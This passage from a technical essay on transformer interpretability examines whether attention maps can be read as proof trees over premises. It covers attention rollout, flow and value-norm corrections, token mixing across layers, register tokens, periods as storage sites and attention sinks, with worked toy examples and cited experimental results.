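Rollout and flow do follow P1 through P3's position, but they ignore the length of the copied vectors, as *LIG* (2026) also points out for rollout. P2 has a larger weight than P3, but that weight multiplies a vector of length 0.2. This is enough to explain why both measures rank the premises incorrectly. If we use P2's true length in layer 2, treat every other vector as having length 1, and rescale Q's row to sum to one, rollout becomes 0.054 for P1, 0.013 for P2 and 0.045 for P3. Flow becomes 0.117, 0.021 and 0.082, so both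 measures now correctly rank P1 and P3 above P2.

Raw attention makes both mistakes.

Rollout also inflates S's share because it ignores vector length. That share is 0.56, four times that of the three premises together, although S's vectors are tiny. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in six real models, including versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, where rollout concentrates on a few unimportant tokens.

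One might suspect the causal mask instead, because P1 comes first. Abnar and Zuidema give no formula for the normalization they recommend, but one way is to divide each score by the score the premise would get if every position spread its attention evenly:

| Measure | P1 | P2 | P3 | Order after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, even attention | 0.164 | 0.139 | 0.123 | |
| Rollout, divided | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.31 | P2, P3, P1 |
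| Flow, even attention | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Flow, divided | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | P3, P2, P1 |

This completely reverses the flow ranking, which is a reason to be wary of flow rankings that ignore position. But P2 is still in the top two for both measures, because dividing by position doesn't correct for the length of its vector.

### Combining the corrections

Since value norms and rollout correct different mistakes, the obvious next step is to use them together. For each position, take the weight times the vector length and rescale the results to sum to one:

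$$n_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,\lVert f(x_k)\rVert}$$

We then halve these shares, add 0.5 for the residual connection, and multiply the layers as in rollout. This also requires vector lengths for layer 1, which we set to 0.05 for S and 1 for everything else.

In layer 2, Q's weighted lengths add up to 0.396, so P3's share is 0.28 / 0.396, or 0.707. In layer 1, P3's weighted lengths are 0.005 from S, 0.8 from P1 and 0.1 from itself. P1 supplies 0.884 of that total, which becomes 0.442 after halving. The rest works in the same way:

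| Route | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q to P1, through P1's position | 0.038 | 0.917 | 0.035 |
| Q to P1, through P3's position | 0.354 | 0.442 | 0.156 |
| **P1, total** | | | **0.19** |
| **P2**, through its own position | 0.045 | 0.917 | **0.04** |
| **P3**, through its own position | 0.354 | 0.555 | **0.20** |

P1 and P3 now score almost the same, and P2 is far behind. The large contribution from P3's position is still there, but the measure divides it between the two premises that the position holds. The tree is the correct one:

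```
               Rex barks
              /         \
P1: Rex is a dog      P3: All dogs bark
```

The errors therefore have separate causes, and correcting only one of them can leave the wrong pair on top.

### Does the residual share matter?

Rollout's assumed residual share of 0.5 is probably too low. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. The average was 19% in BERT and 16% in RoBERTa, whereas rollout's assumption implies 48 to 49%. In the toy model, Q takes 49% of its layer-2 content from other positions under rollout. A residual share of 0.8 would reduce this to about 20%.

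With that share, the combined measure gives 0.040 for P1, 0.018 for P2 and 0.116 for P3. The right pair, P1 and P3, still ranks highest, but P1's lead over P2 is smaller because P1's main route passes through attention twice. P2 would rank above P1 only if attention's share fell below about 2.4%.

Ordinary rollout is less stable:

| Residual share | P1 | P2 | P3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.036 | 0.014 | P1, P2, P3 |
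| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.0385 | P2, P1, P3 |
| 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.023 | P2, P3, P1 |

This measure's ranking therefore depends on a number that nobody measured. P2 ranks above P3 at every value of that number, so changing it would not correct the ranking.

It is possible to measure the share instead. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compute attention's share $\lambda$ in each layer from three lengths:

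$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X + U\rVert + \lVert U\rVert - \lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X + U\rVert}$$

Here $X$ contains the vectors entering the layer and $U$ contains what attention adds. If $X$ has length 10, $U$ has length 2 and their sum has length 10.2, attention's share is 0.11. The researchers used rollout to predict each position's average influence on the next token across many texts, and compared the predictions with gradients. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the mean distance between the predictions and the gradient profile was 0.60 with the fixed share and 0.09 with the measured share. This is a large improvement in predicting average influence by position, but a method could predict that average well without identifying which premises matter in a particular prompt.

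### Would the combination work in a real model?

The toy model can't answer this, because its numbers were chosen so that the two corrections would be sufficient. There is some evidence from BERT. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, tested the same combination on versions of BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews (SST-2), to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and to detect hate speech (HateXplain). They compared each measure's ranking of the tokens with a ranking by gradients multiplied by the input vectors. The rank correlations were:

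| Measure, multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, fixed share of 0.5 (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weights × lengths, no residual share | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weights × lengths, fixed share of 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Weights × lengths, measured share | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The fourth row is the combined measure from the Rex example. It does much better than rollout on all three tasks, and replacing the fixed share with a measured one improves it further. However, the models tested are bidirectional classifiers, and gradients are a less direct standard than removing a premise.

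The same experiments also show that adding a correction can make a measure worse. BERT's layers rescale their vectors in two normalization steps, which the toy model leaves out. When Modarressi and colleagues added only the first step to a measure that had ignored both, the correlations fell to between −0.21 and 0.08. Including both steps raised the correlations to between 0.72 and 0.78. They found that the two steps have opposing effects and suspect that these partly cancel.

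The combined measure also ignores direction, as value norms do. Suppose that P3's contribution to Q in layer 2 (length 0.28) is at right angles to the direction that favors "yes", while P2's (length 0.036) lies along it. The answer would then depend on P2's small contribution instead of P3's large one, but the weights and lengths would not change, so the scores would still be 0.19, 0.04 and 0.20. The right premises score highest in the example only because of what it stipulates about the answer.

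Cunningham and Muça Cirone take direction into account by measuring how far each copied vector points the same way as the attention output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot a_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2}$$

These scores sum to one, and a token whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative score. In tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the scores identified important tokens better than value-norm weighting, which did better than raw attention.

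But a contribution can point the same way as the output without favoring the answer. In the case just described, suppose S, P1 and Q all contribute in P3's direction. P3 dominates the output and scores 0.77, while P2, on which the answer now depends, scores 0.01.

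## Does a token's position still stand for its premise in later layers?

An attention map links positions, so to read it as a proof tree, which links statements, a researcher has to assume that the vector at P3's position still represents P3 when a head reads it. This is true in the first layer, before attention has mixed information between positions. Researchers who read a proof tree from raw weights in later layers assume that it stays roughly true, while rollout and flow were designed on the assumption that it does not.

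### What attention to P3 can deliver

Suppose that in layer 5 the last token of P3 ("All dogs bark") gives a large weight to P1 ("Rex is a dog"). From layer 6 on, a head that reads P3's position could copy any of these:

- "All dogs bark", which is P3 itself.
- "Rex is a dog", which came from P1.
- Both premises together.
- "Rex barks", if a feed-forward network has already combined them.

The attention weight could be the same in all four cases. Two heads could also copy different information from the same position, since each head has its own value matrix.

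This problem is worse in longer proofs. In the puzzle about Erin, she is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. The vector at the end of the second rule could already hold the final conclusion, "Erin is white". The answer position would then need to read only that vector, and an attention map would make it look as if the model used one rule and no facts. The intermediate conclusion, "Erin is rough", has no token of its own, so no column of the map can represent it. If the model derives this conclusion, it has to store it at another token's position.

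The causal mask lets information move only from earlier tokens to later ones, so treating a token's position as standing for its premise is safest for the first premise in a prompt and least safe for the last. MechanisticProbe's prompts put the facts before the rules, so the rules' positions can take in more information from other premises than the facts' positions can.

### How much of a vector comes from its own token

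Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT, a 12-layer bidirectional model from 2018, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. They first tested whether a vector in a later layer could be traced back to its original token. For each layer, they trained a linear map from that layer's vectors back to the input vectors, then picked the input vector in the same text that was closest to the result. In the last layer, this method identified the right token 93% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

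This may overstate how much of the word survives. BERT's input vectors also encode each token's position in the text, so the map could succeed partly by recovering that position. Brunner and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3, which suggests that the map does not rely on it alone.

They then measured how much of a vector comes from its own token. They took the gradient of the vector $e_j$ at position $j$ with respect to each input vector $x_i$, and divided its length by the total for all inputs:

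$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

| After layer | Median share from the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If 58 tokens contributed equally, each would account for 1.7%, so a position's own token still contributes much more than an equal share at the end. But the other tokens together contribute nearly nine-tenths.

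The two results are compatible, because a vector can be easy to recognize and still hold mostly other content. The second result matters more for proof trees, because even if a probe identified a vector as P3's with complete confidence, a head could still be copying other content from it, such as "Rex is a dog".

Some of this mixing does no harm. In BERT, a token's nearest neighbors contributed most at every depth, although tokens more than ten places away gained influence in the deeper layers. If the premises are long sentences, much of the mixing happens within a premise and doesn't affect an analysis that treats each premise as a unit. Mixing between premises is more likely when they are short. In the Rex prompt, for example, "cats", which belongs to the distractor, is only five tokens before "bark".

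### How much each layer adds

The 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for BERT in 2021, well below rollout's fixed half, is an average of what they call the mixing ratio. To compute it, they split the output of each attention step exactly into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } i \rVert}$$

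The part from position $i$ includes the residual connection and whatever the heads copy from $i$. Raw attention weights, which ignore the residual connection, would give an average of 97%.

The ratio varies widely around its average, from 1.3% to 61.3%, so any fixed share will be badly wrong at some positions. It also depends on model size. It was 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest, which can spread the mixing over more layers. BERT mixed relatively large amounts of context into masked positions, which are its closest equivalent to an answer position, since it has to predict a missing word there. It mixed less into the positions of ordinary words, which are the ones that have to stand for premises.

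Even a small ratio compounds across layers. If every layer replaced 19% of a vector, the position's own token would account for about 8% of it after 12 layers. Brunner and colleagues' figure of 10.7% is close to this, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because the same calculation gives 81% after one layer, where they measured 30.6%.

Brunner and colleagues add up the lengths of the other tokens' contributions, while Kobayashi and colleagues add the contributions as vectors first, so that opposite ones cancel. Brunner and colleagues' gradients also pass through the feed-forward networks, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out. In both studies mixing is extensive after a dozen layers, but the results differ on how quickly it builds up. Both studies cover bidirectional models from 2018 and 2019, and a much deeper model with a causal mask could behave differently.

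### A transformer that climbs trees

These measurements come from ordinary text and don't show how mixing affects an inference. The clearest case of that is the small transformer with the deduction heads. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained it to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists a tree's edges, then the goal and the root, and the model has to produce the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

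In a simplified example, the edges are 3→5, 7→3, 9→7 and 9→1, the start is 9 and the goal is 5. The correct next node is 7. Each edge is two tokens, one for its source and one for its target.

In layer 1, the head copies the source of every edge to the position of its target, so the position of "→5" holds the whole edge 3→5. Brinkmann and colleagues confirmed this by using a probe to recover the edge from the target's position. The probe's F1 score rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it. At the source's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the mask prevents that position from attending to the target that follows it.

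Layer 1 also copies the goal to the final position. From there the model works backward, one edge per layer:

| Layer | The final position attends to | Literal reading | What the head copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | →5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | →3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | →7 | 7 | 9 |

After layer 1, the literal reading of the attention weights is one step behind at every layer. In layer 2, for example, it suggests that the model used token 5 again, when the model actually retrieved token 3, which the final position never attended to.

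Causal evidence supports this account of the heads. If the head in layer 3 supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped outputs between such trees, a method called causal scrubbing, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

If the two tokens of an edge count as one premise, the attention in layers 2 to 4 picks out the right premises, 3→5, 7→3 and 9→7, in the order in which the model used them. The mixing happened between tokens of the same premise, so each token's position still stood for its premise.

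The model runs out of layers on paths of more than five edges, so it works backward from several other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't need for anything else. These "register tokens" are commas, or tokens whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. At the final position, the model then reads a stored path and joins it to the partial path already there.

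The register position holds a chain of several edges from elsewhere in the prompt. Someone who saw the final position attend to a comma in the attention map would probably dismiss it, and if the register were part of an edge, they would wrongly credit that edge. A probe recovered these chains with an F1 of 92.82 out of 100. Replacing the register vectors with vectors from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The effect was not total, so the model also relies on something else for the longer paths.

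The registers also select their starting nodes before the model processes the goal, so some of the paths they compute will be irrelevant to the question. A researcher who added every chain of attention to the proof tree would include steps that the answer doesn't depend on.

Attention is most misleading in the final two layers, where the heads also use a fallback for hard cases. In this fallback, the edge that matters most to the answer gets almost no attention, because the heads attend to the target of every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to makes its target a less likely answer and its source a more likely one. The current node's children don't become less likely, because the heads ignore the edges leading to them, and those with children of their own become more likely.

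These results come from a model with 1.2 million parameters trained on a single artificial task. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward. They say it remains unclear whether language models trained on ordinary text use similar mechanisms.

### Statements stored at periods

In ordinary text, the period is a natural place to store a statement because it has little content of its own and, under a causal mask, is the first position that can attend to the whole sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the hypothesis that the vector at a period encodes the sentence before it. They cite earlier evidence that one can reconstruct the preceding text reasonably well from the vector at a punctuation mark, and that punctuation carries information about a sentence's truth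 and sentiment.

A useful summary of a premise has to record how the words fit together, since "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" contain the same words. McCoy and colleagues therefore tried to approximate the vector at the period after each list or sentence as a sum of terms, each pairing a word with its role, such as subject or object. They report finding this structure in all seven open models they studied, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B (both 2025).

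A vector can encode a sentence even if later layers don't read the sentence from that position. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly with logic puzzles. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules. Accuracy was between 93% and 96%.

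The main experiment swaps vectors between prompts. One prompt begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." The researchers ran the first prompt, replaced the vector at its first period with the one from the second prompt, and asked the model whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though the prompt had mentioned Ben, it must have gotten the fact from the vector at the period.

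In GPT-2, swapping the period worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate stayed just above 20% at most layers but jumped to around 60% at layer 4. Swapping the sentence's words but not its period worked well in the earliest layers and stopped working at about the layer where swapping the period worked best. The obvious explanation is that the content moves from the words to the period in the first few layers, and other positions then read it from there. In Gemma, swapping the period had a negligible effect at every layer.

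On similar puzzles, the models differed in whether a token's position still stood for its premise in later layers. However, Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's parameters and made only small updates to the other two models, so the fine-tuning itself might have caused GPT-2 to rely on its periods.

They also set vectors to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the model still answered well when only the periods and question mark kept their vectors, and poorly when only those lost them. But keeping only the question mark's vector was also enough in those layers, so the result isn't strong evidence that information is stored at periods. The question mark is the last token of the prompt, and if the model gives its answer there, the information has to reach that position eventually, wherever it was stored before.

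Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector of the final word in an "if … then" rule, for example swapping "happy" for "great". In GPT-2, the answer changed to match the swap about 50% of the time in the first layer but only about 5% by layer 6. From layer 6 on, the model was no longer taking the rule's conclusion from the word that states it, so attention to that word in layer 8 would be poor evidence that the model was reading the rule.

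With rules of the form "All blue things are nice", the rate never fell below about 40% in any model, and Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models use the word again in every layer. But if the answer comes from the last position, changing an earlier position after the final layer can't affect it, because no layer remains to carry the change across. A simpler explanation for a rate of 40% at that point is that the model probably gives the expected answer that often without the swap. In DeepSeek and Gemma the rate was constant across the layers, as it would also be if the swap did nothing.

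When a model stores a premise at the period that ends it, the premise's score depends on how the token weights are combined. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to the period after "All dogs bark" and almost nothing to the three words. Leaving out punctuation gives the premise a score near zero, averaging over all four tokens gives about 0.125, and summing them gives about 0.5. However, a period can also be an attention sink, so a high sum alone doesn't show that the head retrieved the premise.

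### When mixing does not spoil the reading

Mixing is a serious problem only if one can't tell which information moved to which position. Brinkmann and colleagues used attention to work this out. Each head in their model put nearly all its weight on a single position, so the researchers could follow the copying from layer to layer and predict which path each register should hold. They used those predictions as the labels for the probe that scored 92.82. Tracing attention through the layers therefore revealed the stored contents quite accurately, even though reading a single layer's attention literally fails in the same model.

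This depended on favorable conditions. The model had only one head per layer, so the researchers never had to decide how to combine heads, and nearly all the weight fell on one position, so the source was rarely in doubt. A large language model has dozens of heads in each layer, and many of them spread their weight over many positions.

Corrected measures are available for less tidy models. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) object to rollout's equal split, as Kobayashi and colleagues do. They score each position by how close its contribution is to the attention step's output vector, including the residual connection, and multiply these scores through the layers as rollout does. They tested both methods on BERT with film reviews by deleting the tokens each method scored highest. The probability of the predicted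 label fell by an average of 0.090 for rollout and 0.308 for their method.

Most of that gain came from measuring closeness. A version that used the lengths of the contributions, which already included a measured residual share, reached only 0.148. Measuring the amount of mixing accurately helps, but we also need to know which contributions shaped the result. These results come from classifiers from 2018 and 2019.

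Another defense is to rely on early layers. In BERT, a position's own token always contributed most to its representation in the first three layers. This gives some support to MechanisticProbe's selection scores, which level off at layer 2, but less to its height scores, which also draw on the middle layers. But the defense may work only in the very first layers. Brinkmann and colleagues' model had merged each edge into one position after a single layer, and GPT-2 and DeepSeek had apparently moved the first sentence's information to its period by layer 4.

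### A test for a given model

Since models differ, a researcher who wants to read a proof tree from attention has to check whether positions still stand for their premises in the model being studied. For the Rex prompt, the researcher can use the swapping method, running the prompt once as written and once with "Rex is a cat" in place of P1. The wording of P3 is the same in both runs, so any difference between its vectors must have come from P1.

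We can now copy P3's vectors from the second run into the first after some layer, changing nothing else. If "yes" becomes less likely, the later layers are getting information about Rex from P3's position, and attention to P3 in those layers can't count as use of P3 alone. We can then do the same with P1's vectors. If swapping them no longer affects the answer, later layers no longer get P1 from its own position, and their attention to P1 is no evidence that the model used it. Repeating both swaps after every layer would show up to which layer each position stands for its premise. A swap after the final layer should have no effect, which provides the baseline missing from the experiment on "all" rules.

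Finding an intermediate conclusion takes a different pair of prompts, and the test is causal scrubbing applied to sentences. If the period after Erin's first rule holds "Erin is rough", replacing its vector with the matching vector from a prompt that reaches the same conclusion by another route, such as "Erin is tall. If someone is tall then they are rough.", should leave the answer unchanged. Replacing it with a vector from a prompt in which Erin turns out to be kind should change the answer, unless the model can derive "rough" again somewhere else.

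A cruder option is to stop the premises from attending to one another, so that each premise's position holds only that premise in every layer. If the model still answers correctly, it can do the task without mixing premises at their own positions, and its attention under that restriction is much easier to interpret. But the model may do the task differently without the restriction.

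## Does heavy attention mean that anything was read?

Even when a token's position still represents its premise, a head can give that position a large weight and copy almost nothing from it. Much of a language model's attention goes to positions like this, called attention sinks, most often the first token of the prompt. Xiao and colleagues coined the term in 2023, but *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to studies from 2019 that called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

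### How much attention goes to sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the positions in a 64-token text give the first token an average weight above 0.3. Attention spread evenly would give about 0.07. By this standard, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL had a sink, as did 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. With sequences of random tokens, the figures were still between 70% and 91%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on what the text says.

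*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measures the share of attention itself in the smallest GPT-2, and *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measures it in ten models that take both images and text.

| Model | Share of attention on the main text sink | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 0.56 | Ran-Milo and colleagues |
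| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | almost 0.80 | Barbero and colleagues |
| Pixtral-12B (2024) | 0.49 | Zhang and colleagues |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 0.62 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 0.74 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-12B (2026) | 0.10 | Zhang and colleagues |

These averages cover different layers and positions, so small differences between rows mean little. The Llama figure needs some caution because Barbero and colleagues also report 80% for a different quantity, the share of that model's heads with a strong sink. Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and its figure comes from the few layers that can attend to the whole prompt.

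### Why sinks form

The leading explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing in the text matches its query (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies). Softmax also can't give any position a weight of exactly zero (Lee, 2025, *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*). So if a head has nothing useful to copy, the simplest way for it to add almost nothing to the residual stream is to put most of its weight on a position with a very short value vector.

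Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, which marks the beginning of the text. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models with sigmoid attention, which weights each position separately and doesn't make the weights sum to one. No sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that the softmax matters, though Gu and colleagues claim only that it is at least part of the cause.

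The causal mask helps explain which position becomes the sink. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes Xiao and colleagues as arguing that the earliest tokens are a convenient place for surplus weight because every later position can attend to them. But sinks also form without a causal mask, as in BERT, where the separator token is a sink. When Gu and colleagues let the tokens of a short prefix attend to one another, sinks appeared on other prefix tokens as well as the first.

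Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. In a deep model or a long prompt, repeated mixing could make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the start token limits this because it mixes in almost nothing. To test the effect in Gemma 7B, they changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the vectors at other positions much more when the start token was removed. However, Gemma was trained with a start token, so removing it may have effects besides changing the rate of mixing.

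Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues report this pattern in the Llama 3.1 family, but Gu and colleagues found it in only one of the five families they compared. If sinks limit mixing, they help when reading proof trees from attention, because P3's position would still represent P3 after more layers.

Other work explains how attention sinks form. In many models, a few entries of the first token's residual stream have very large values, called massive activations. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2's first feed-forward network produces these entries from the vector that encodes position 1. The resulting keys align with a constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query, which raises the attention scores from all later positions to the first.

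They then intervened on each part. Giving the first token the second token's position vector reduced the first token's average weight from 0.56 to 0.02, while blanking out its content left the average at 0.56. In GPT-2, the sink therefore depends on the token's position rather than its content. Many other models have sinks without such a constant in their queries, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form differently in different architectures. This is compatible with the softmax explanation, which concerns why training produces sinks at all.

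### What sinks do to a proof tree

Suppose GPT-2 gets the Rex prompt with no start token in front. The first token is then "Rex", which belongs to P1, and every later position gives it a large weight. Read literally, the attention map makes P1 a premise of everything, including P2 and P3. The inference does need P1, so the tree might look right by luck. If we moved the distractor "All cats purr" to the front, it would get the large weights instead.

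A start token or some solved examples at the beginning of the prompt would move this sink away from the premises. But sinks can also form later in the prompt, so the weights on the premises could still be misleading. Zhang and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B's main sink is a newline in its opening instructions, and Su and colleagues include delimiters and words with little meaning among the usual sinks. If the sink is the period after P2, P2 gets the extra weight.

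Sinks also leave little weight for the premises. If the start token takes 0.8, then 24 premises and a question share the remaining 0.2, an average of 0.008 each. Within one head this doesn't affect the ranking, because the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \exp(s_{ij} - s_{ik})$$

The sink's score doesn't appear in the formula. A ranking looks the same whether the head is working or idle. An idle head might give P2 a weight of 0.02 and P3 a weight of 0.01. P2 then has twice P3's attention, but the head has copied little from either.

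Averaging over heads makes this worse. Take a layer with ten heads, of which one retrieves the right premises and nine are idle. With invented weights from the answer position, we get:

| | Start token | P1 | P2 | P3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working head | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Each idle head | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average of all ten | 0.87 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.038 |

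The working head, the only one that retrieved anything, gives P3 and P1 much more attention than the distractor, P2. But P2 ranks first among the premises in the average across heads, because small differences in the idle heads' attention together outweigh the working head's. MechanisticProbe also averages attention across heads, so idle heads may have lowered its selection scores.

### How tracing attention back favors the first token

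The first token's advantage grows when researchers trace attention back through the layers. Hou and colleagues prove this in the appendix that led them to avoid such tracing. They assume one head per layer and keep track of the first token's share at each position. Call this share $r_i^{(l)}$ for position $i$ after layer $l$. Every layer averages the shares from the layer below:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{(l)}\, r_j^{(l-1)}$$

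Suppose that every position gives the first token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in every layer. The first position can attend only to itself, so its own share is always 1. Now let $m^{(l)}$ be the largest share that all the other tokens together have at any position after layer $l$. At least $\varepsilon$ of what a position takes in comes from position 1, where the other tokens have no share. At most $1-\varepsilon$ comes from positions where their share is no more than $m^{(l-1)}$. Therefore

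$$m^{(l)} \le (1-\varepsilon)\, m^{(l-1)}$$

Before the first layer, $m$ is 1. After $L$ layers it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, so the first token's share at every position is at least

$$r_i^{(L)} \ge 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L$$

The paper states the intermediate step of its proof for a single position. That step can fail, because a position can attend to another position that has a smaller first-token share. Using the maximum over positions fixes the proof.

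With 32 layers, the bound guarantees a share of at least 0.97 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but only 0.03 if $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It is strong only if the first token gets substantial weight everywhere, as a sink does. The paper defines $\varepsilon$ as the smallest attention weight. In a prompt of 100 tokens, that can't exceed 0.01, so the guaranteed minimum would be at most 0.28. But the proof uses only the weights on the first token, so $\varepsilon$ can be the smallest of those instead.

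The first token's share can be large even when the bound is weak, because the causal mask can make that token dominate without any sink. If every position spreads its attention evenly, the other tokens' combined share at position $n$ is at most $(n-1)/2^L$ after $L$ layers. Each layer averages the shares at positions 1 to $n$, which halves this limit because the average of $0, 1, \dots, n-1$ is $(n-1)/2$. At position 100 after 32 layers, the other tokens' share is less than one ten-millionth. So finding that the first token dominates a deep model's traced attention isn't evidence that the model has a sink.

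Hou and colleagues say they follow Abnar and Zuidema in modeling attention as flows, but their recursion is attention rollout without the residual connection's share. Including a residual share of 0.5 halves $\varepsilon$, which lowers the bound from 0.97 to 0.81. With even attention, the first token would still have at least 99% at position 100.

These are shares of attention weight, although Hou and colleagues call $r$ an "information ratio". Like rollout's shares, they leave out the lengths of the value vectors.

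### Dropping the sink from the calculation

The simplest remedy is to ignore the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one, but the result depends on whether one rescales before or after averaging across heads. In the ten-head example, rescaling after averaging leaves the order unchanged, with P2's score 1.3 times P3's. Rescaling each head first increases the ratio to 2.6, because an idle head's leftover weights then count as much as the working head's.

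The same choice arises with rollout. Take the two-layer model from the worked example and move 0.06 of Q's layer-2 weight from P2 to the start token, so that Q gives 0.66 to the start token, 0.06 to P1, 0.12 to P2 and 0.14 to P3. We can then drop the sink after multiplying the layers, or drop it from each layer before multiplying. We could also treat attention to the sink as doing nothing and add its weight to the position's own share. The table gives each premise's share of the total for the three premises:

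| Treatment of the sink | P1 | P2 | P3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it at the end | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | P1, P3, P2 |
| Drop it in every layer | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 | P1, P2, P3 |
| Add its weight to the position's own share | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | P2, P1, P3 |

Three reasonable treatments rank the premises in three different orders. In layer 1, P2's position attends mostly to the sink, so dropping the sink there raises the share of its own content that P2 keeps from 0.6 to 1. P3's position attends mostly to P1, so its own share hardly changes. Only the first treatment ranks the distractor, P2, last, and only because the sink happens to dilute P2's share. None of the treatments corrects for P2's short value vector.

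Removing the start token from the prompt, unlike excluding it from the analysis, changes the model's computation. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing it can substantially worsen the performance of models that learned to rely on it. The resulting attention map might be cleaner, but it would describe a model working under abnormal conditions.

### Measuring what the sink supplies

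Weighting attention by value norm directly corrects for sinks that receive attention but add little to the output. Zhang and colleagues studied image tokens that act as sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. These tokens received between 29% and 77% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

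The researchers then changed the sinks' keys so that queries no longer matched them, but left the sinks' value vectors unchanged. The freed attention went to the text sink, not to the rest of the image. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, so the models had not depended much on the tokens they attended to most. Before the change, the most-attended image token was never on the object in the question. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of the images, depending on the model, although the object had gained no attention.

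The cleaned maps were also better for locating objects. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B take a second look at the most-attended part of an image. That part missed the object in 78% of cases when they chose it from the raw map, but in only 10% when they used the cleaned one. Attention outside the sinks can therefore be good evidence of where the relevant input is. But when they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times and accuracy stayed the same, so more attention to the object did not mean that the model used it more.

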